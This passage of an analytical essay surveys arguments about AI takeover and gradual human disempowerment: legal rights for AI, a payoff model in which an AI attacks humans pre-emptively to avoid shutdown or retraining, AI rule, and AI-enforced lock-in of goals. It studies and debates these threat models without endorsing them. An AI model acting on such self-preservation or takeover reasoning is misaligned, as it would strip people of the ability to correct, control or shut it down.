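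Owners also need someone to defend their title. The Māori lost most of their land through sales, under laws written by the buyers' parliament. Villagers in Peru lost communal land when a new state stopped recognising communal ownership. People who relied on AI systems to manage their investments, draft their laws and run their courts would be in a similar position if those systems favoured other owners. They might not notice, since they would depend on the same systems to read the accounts.

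Tax revenue could support people who own nothing. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI's economic risks, proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI, named after the small pieces of text that language models process. It argues that governments must introduce the tax before AI provides most of their revenue, because governments that no longer depend on their citizens will have little incentive to look after them.

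The paper supports this with the example of rentier states, which live mainly from natural resources rather than from their people's work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend a good deal of oil money on their citizens but give them little say. These two countries show that a population can be both comfortable and disempowered. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it was one long before it found the oil. Together, these cases are better evidence for acting early than for the claim that rents make people poor.

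### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems themselves a reason to keep the peace. Today an AI is its owner's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will switch it off or retrain it, so a capable AI has reason to strike first, which gives people more reason to switch it off quickly. In their model each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

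| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty wouldn't solve it, because the victim of a successful attack would have no court to enforce it. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't be credible either, because people could withdraw that right whenever keeping the AI running became inconvenient.

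Their solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain because the stakes would be small. In the model, each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack, and there are more deals to come. Keeping the peace is then the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to do the same.

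This calculation gives future deals the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that if an AI discounts the future, peace generally just requires more deals, but this is true only up to a point. If each deal is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Peace requires a discount of less than 0.06 per cent per deal. At one deal a day, an AI that discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year will attack. The numbers are only illustrative, but trade will always fail to keep the peace if the AI is impatient enough.

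Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today, and Israelis became more likely to vote for peace after researchers gave them a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares. In these cases, each side would have lost something by doing without the other. The Māori sold food to British settlers for decades, but British troops still invaded the Waikato once there were enough settlers.

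This is the commitment problem again, which Salib and Goldstein partly recognise. They would deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, because a sudden gain in power could make attacking worthwhile. They would also let these systems keep their property only if they didn't use it to become more dangerous. Such rules work while humans can enforce them. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI able to win with trivial losses would have no reason to trade, and that rights stop protecting people once human labour has no value to AI.

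Property rights could also speed up the loss of human influence, because they would let AI systems accumulate wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to its proposal for the "A-corp", a human-owned, company-like legal form for AI agents. It replies that the profits from automating work will go to somebody in any case, and that the remedies for other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. But it matters a great deal who gets the profits, because an A-corp that pays its human owner keeps people in the economy in a way that an AI with its own bank account does not.

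### The argument that states and firms would stop serving people

A political remedy requires a government that still responds to people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that elections are only part of what keeps governments responsive. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and firms need them as workers and customers. Even a dictator has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to obey. If machines can do all this work, people keep their formal rights but lose the leverage that made others respect those rights.

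The losses reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff grows richer and can spend more on lobbying and persuasion, which wins it laws that favour more automation. A state that raises most of its money from AI companies has more to gain from pleasing them than from pleasing voters. If protesters fill the streets, it can send machines that will shoot without the hesitation human soldiers have sometimes shown. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each step may look sensible to the person taking it.

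Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment for a time, but it makes everyone dependent on a state that no longer needs them. In a model by Esteban and colleagues, rulers who lived from rents and gained little from people's labour had the most to gain from killing them.

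An evolutionary version of the argument relies on competition rather than politics. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute to the economy. One state is devoted to keeping its people happy, while the other spends less on them and more on technology. The second grows stronger, may conquer the first, and may eventually get rid of its own people as well. Competition produces this result even if no AI dislikes humans.

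How serious this is depends on whether the cost of supporting people grows with the economy. Say both states could grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvested everything, but the kinder one spends a tenth of what it could invest on its people, so it grows by 18 per cent. After a century its rival is more than five times as large. If the kinder state instead spends a fixed amount each year, equal to a tenth of what it could invest in the first year, it never falls more than about 10 per cent behind, because that amount becomes a smaller share of its growing economy. Supporting people would therefore be a minor handicap if they were content with a steady standard of living, but it could be fatal to the state if they insisted on a constant share of the economy.

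The article also offers a more hopeful possibility. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so they might leave Earth to people and mine the outer planets. Bacteria similarly survived the arrival of animals. This requires machines to find space more attractive than the land they already occupy, or people to persuade them to go.

The most common objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and stop it. They would have years to do so, and at the start they would hold nearly all the votes and property. Rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little but vote in large numbers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures would spread between institutions, so people would have to defend their position through governments and media that AI was already changing. That would make resistance harder later, but it doesn't explain why voters would fail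 to stop the process in the early years, when millions had lost their jobs and everyone knew AI was the cause.

If everyone had a capable AI that faithfully served their interests, it could also warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because an AI that serves one company well will help it outcompete companies that keep their human staff. People would need AI systems that helped them cooperate, and laws that also bound their competitors.

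Another criticism, made in *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), is that such scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could cut the consumer spending that pays for new data centres, and strikes or riots could close the chip factories and power stations on which AI still depends. Such an interruption would give people time to change course if it came before machines could run the supply chain alone.

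## What human survival without power means for the long run

People could lose control of their future in a sudden takeover or through gradual disempowerment, yet might still live on for a very long time. Many philosophers who study threats to humanity put this outcome in the same category as extinction, even if the survivors are comfortable. Whether that is fair depends on what a person values and whether the survivors could ever regain control.

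### Existential catastrophe without extinction

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three forms it could take. Humans could die out, civilisation could collapse for good, or civilisation could survive but get stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

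Potential here means everything that humans and their descendants might do over millions or billions of years, perhaps across many galaxies. People who live on one planet with an AI's permission, and can never leave or change the rules, have lost nearly all of that potential. Their situation easily fits Bostrom's wording, but it fits Ord's third form less well if they are happy.

*Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord also says his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of whatever succeeds our species. If AI systems took over and went on to lead good lives, they could fulfil part of the potential he has in mind. *Losing the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a much bleaker future in which machines harvest the energy of every star for thousands of light years without anyone being happy about it.

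Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether existential catastrophe should be defined as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The choice matters if survivors have a small chance of recovery. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance of regaining control, and a future under AI rule is worth almost nothing. Humanity has in one sense kept its potential, because the best futures are still possible, but it has lost about 99 per cent of its expected value.

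Some critics object to existential risk as a category. *Existential risk is badly named* proposes discussing extinction and collapse separately from flawed or stagnant futures, because many more moral theories agree that extinction and collapse are bad than agree that such futures are. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom leaves out genocide, even though people who commit it try to permanently eliminate some ways of being human. By that reasoning, humanity lost something irreplaceable when the Beothuk disappeared, even though its future resources stayed the same.

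### How values change the verdict

The table compares four outcomes, with invented figures for the two in which people survive under AI rule.

| Outcome | People now alive who survive | Share of future resources that humans direct |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 8 billion | Nearly all |
| AI rule, 25% die | 6 billion | A billionth |
| AI rule, 90% die | 800 million | A billionth |
| Extinction | None | None |

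The two middle rows differ by 5.2 billion deaths. That difference matters hugely to someone who cares about the people now alive, and so does Greenblatt and Yudkowsky's disagreement about whether a takeover would kill half of us or all of us. Someone who cares only about how future resources are used would consider the middle rows equally bad, and both almost as bad as extinction.

A billionth may be more than it sounds. The speed of light and the expansion of the universe limit Earth's influence to a few billion galaxies, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. If the number is four billion, a billionth is four galaxies, with hundreds of billions of stars. An AI that left humanity only the solar system would give it far less than a billionth, but even that would be enormous by present standards. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts the solar system's energy at about a billion times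 the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Such a share is close to nothing only if value rises in proportion to resources. If every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, then going from one solar system to four galaxies adds more than half the value that going from one solar system to everything would add. Most people probably value their own wealth in roughly this way, but it is less obvious that this holds for a population, because twice the resources could support twice as many people, and some philosophers think that would be twice as good.

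Counting disempowerment with extinction also affects priorities. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, from "Flourishing", how good the future is if we avoid one. A living but permanently disempowered humanity has not survived in this sense. He supposes, for illustration, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that the future will then be 10 per cent as good as the best we could achieve. Removing every threat to survival would add 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent of 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. He concedes that the second task is probably harder to make progress on.

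This arithmetic treats a future run by AI systems as worth roughly nothing. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill himself explains why that assumption needs an argument. An AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation, so a takeover is bad for the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. If human-run futures are worth 10 per cent of the best possible future and the AI's would be worth 4 per cent, a takeover loses 6 percentage points of value. If the AI's would be worth 12 per cent, a takeover would improve the long run even if it killed everyone. MacAskill suspects that most readers will expect the AI civilisation to be worse, but the less someone expects of human-run futures, the less value a takeover can destroy on this measure. Someone can object to a takeover that kills billions of people without settling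 which civilisation would be better.

### Survival that could be worse than extinction

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, take seriously the possibility that a future with humans in it would be worse than an empty one. People might have terrible lives that they could not escape, or powerful agents might harm other beings on a vast scale. Risks of astronomical amounts of suffering are called s-risks. They think deliberate cruelty is the less likely danger, because future agents would probably value some of what we value, or things we don't care about either way, and would very rarely value exactly what we find terrible. They worry more about indifference, as in factory farming, which people developed because they wanted cheap meat and not because they wanted to hurt animals.

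*Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, an online essay, argues for a gentler outcome. Conquerors exploited their subjects, and farmers confine animals, because they benefit from it. A mature superintelligence could produce anything people offer better itself, so it would have no practical reason to treat them badly. Like Greenblatt, the essay argues that even slight concern would be enough to keep people alive, and it expects that concern to give them excellent lives too. Its rough guesses are 20 per cent for extinction, 2 per cent for humans getting a significant share of the universe, and 1 per cent for an s-risk, broadly defined. Nearly all the remaining probability is for survival in reasonable comfort without power.

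One commenter replied that this outcome is fragile. If the AI cared a little less, it would use humanity's resources for something else, and if it cared a little more, it would give human opinions some weight. The argument also applies only once the AI no longer needs people. While it still needed technicians early on, it could exploit them much as the Spaniards exploited the Andean miners.

The usual argument for preferring survival in bad conditions to extinction is that survivors might later improve their situation. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss a related benefit, option value, which comes from leaving a decision to people who will know more. They think it is small here because most of the expected harm comes from futures in which indifferent or malicious agents, rather than wiser humans, are in control.

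The value of surviving without power depends on the chance of regaining it. Suppose each century under a bad regime counts as −1, each century after people regain control counts as +1, and extinction counts as 0, over a million years. If people had a 1 per cent chance of regaining control each century, and then kept it, they could expect about 100 bad centuries and 9,900 good ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, they could expect about 9,500 bad centuries and 500 good ones. In this example, survival is better than extinction if the chance of regaining control is higher than about 1 in 6,300 per century.

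Some conquered peoples did far better than that. Messenia became independent about 300 years after Sparta conquered it, and Bolivians elected an indigenous president a little over 450 years after the Spanish conquest. These are success stories, so they exaggerate the usual rate of recovery. They also depended on conditions that might not exist under AI rule.

### Whether the old routes back to influence would work

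Conquerors died, and their heirs sometimes changed their minds. None of the New Zealand politicians who confiscated Māori land in the 1860s was still alive in 1975, when parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal. MacAskill calls death a natural brake on the persistence of values and power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

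The example may prove less than he thinks, because Stalin wanted power for himself. If every copy of Stalin did too, the Politburo would be full of equally talented rivals. Exact copying produces loyalty only if the goal is an outcome in the world, such as enforcing a particular constitution, rather than personal power.

Empires also broke up. The Chinese got their state back when the Manchu Qing dynasty fell, but the end of Spanish rule in Peru left native villagers with less protection than before. If AI systems split into factions, the winners would probably be other AI systems. People might gain if a faction needed their help, as Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans, but they would need to have something to offer. In the very long run, distance could make splits more likely, because a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

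An outside power, the Theban army, freed Messenia. If an AI controlled the whole Earth, no human state would be beyond its reach. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any civilisation dominating Earth would eventually compete with aliens, but he expects them in roughly a billion years. The aliens might not treat humans any better than the AI did.

In Gaul, the conquerors and the conquered intermarried until they became one people. An uploaded human could perhaps join the ruling AI systems in a similar way, by adding to its own abilities until it was their equal, but only if those systems allowed it. In *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline*, the AI instead makes humanity harmless, perhaps by letting people live in a computer with no direct access to the physical world.

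Moral appeals look more promising, at least for winning better treatment. Las Casas appealed to values the Spanish Crown already held, arguing that its own religion condemned what the colonists were doing, and the New Laws of 1542 partly reflected his campaign. An AI trained on human writing might respond to a similar argument if it already cared somewhat about people. Even if its goals were fixed, it could learn that it was failing to achieve them. But the Crown protected Indians without giving them a share in governing the empire, and an AI could treat humans the same way.

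The survivors might also stop wanting power. Spicer thought that friction with the state strengthened a conquered people's solidarity. MacAskill expects that rulers with advanced technology could choose the preferences of the AI systems they created, and probably those of human children too. Such rulers would not need to watch subjects who they knew would never rebel. A people ruled this way could have many descendants and keep its language and customs without ever trying to regain control.

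### The argument for lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most detailed case that AI could make a political order permanent. They call a feature of the world locked in when people could not at first have predicted its long-run outcome, but the range of likely outcomes later became much smaller. A locked-in feature can still change, as in a society bound to alternate forever between two forms of government.

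MacAskill summarises how a dominant power could do this:

1. It decides which rules or goals it wants to preserve, and trains an artificial general intelligence to understand and enforce them.
2. It puts this AI in charge, or makes every military and police machine obey the rules and stop anyone from building machines that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
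4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

Humans have no equivalent of the last step, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. An AI that had seized power for itself would already have its goals, so it could skip most of the first step.

Keeping several copies protects well against accidental damage. Suppose each stored copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in a year, and the system compares the copies yearly and repairs any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 3 in a million. With eleven, it is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. These figures assume independent failures, and any flaw in the original would be in every copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that AI-based institutions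 could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

A regime doesn't have to be this secure at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who are safe for ten years and use the time to make themselves safe for another twenty, then forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the danger shrinks at each stage. If the rulers' chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first stage and halves with each stage after that, they have about an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever. If it stays at 10 per cent, they have only a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years, and they will certainly fall eventually.

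### Error, drift and competition

Even supporters have been unsure about lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky listed it among the weakest parts of his argument that this century could decide the long-run future. He called his discussion hand-wavy and noted that it relied on informal notes by Riedel, not an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later filled some of that gap, but its argument is about machines that nobody has built.

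Hanson mainly objects that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Companies, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change a great deal. People change their minds during their lives. Software can be copied perfectly, but it still gets altered and stops working properly. He doubts that AI systems would keep their values in a separate part unaffected by the rest of their learning.

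None of Hanson's organisations could reload its founders, however, and software usually fails because the machines and users around it change. MacAskill thinks such changes would gradually stop as a civilisation discovered nearly everything there was to discover and learned to manage natural disasters. That seems reasonable for the distant future, but less so for the first decades, when technology would be changing faster than ever.

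During that period, an AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would need a way to give it the intended goals, which its own developers had failed to find. It could refuse to build one, and *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* suggests that early AI systems might stop all such work until they knew how to do it safely. But a system that stops improving can keep power only if it has no rivals or its rivals stop too.

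Hanson thinks a single AI is unlikely to pull so far ahead that it can impose its will everywhere. MacAskill replies that lock-in does not require a single ruler. Two powers could build AI systems to enforce a permanent treaty, after each had checked that the other's systems would obey it. They could also reach a lasting stalemate if star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Earlier defensive advantages, such as castles, all eventually disappeared, but MacAskill thinks one that still held when technology stopped advancing could be permanent. He estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

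Drift in an AI's goals would not necessarily help the survivors. The heirs of human conquerors who changed their minds had human sympathies and lived among the people their ancestors had conquered. An AI's goals could drift in any direction, including away from the slight concern that was keeping people alive. *Permanent disempowerment is the baseline* points out that if the AI systems prevented drift, that concern would last as long as the rest of their goals.

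What people obtained at the beginning would then matter a great deal. If star systems are easy to defend, people who received the solar system in an early settlement could keep it for just as long as the AI systems kept everything else. But they would have to control the machines that defended it. If an AI controlled those machines, people would keep the solar system only as long as the AI wanted them to.
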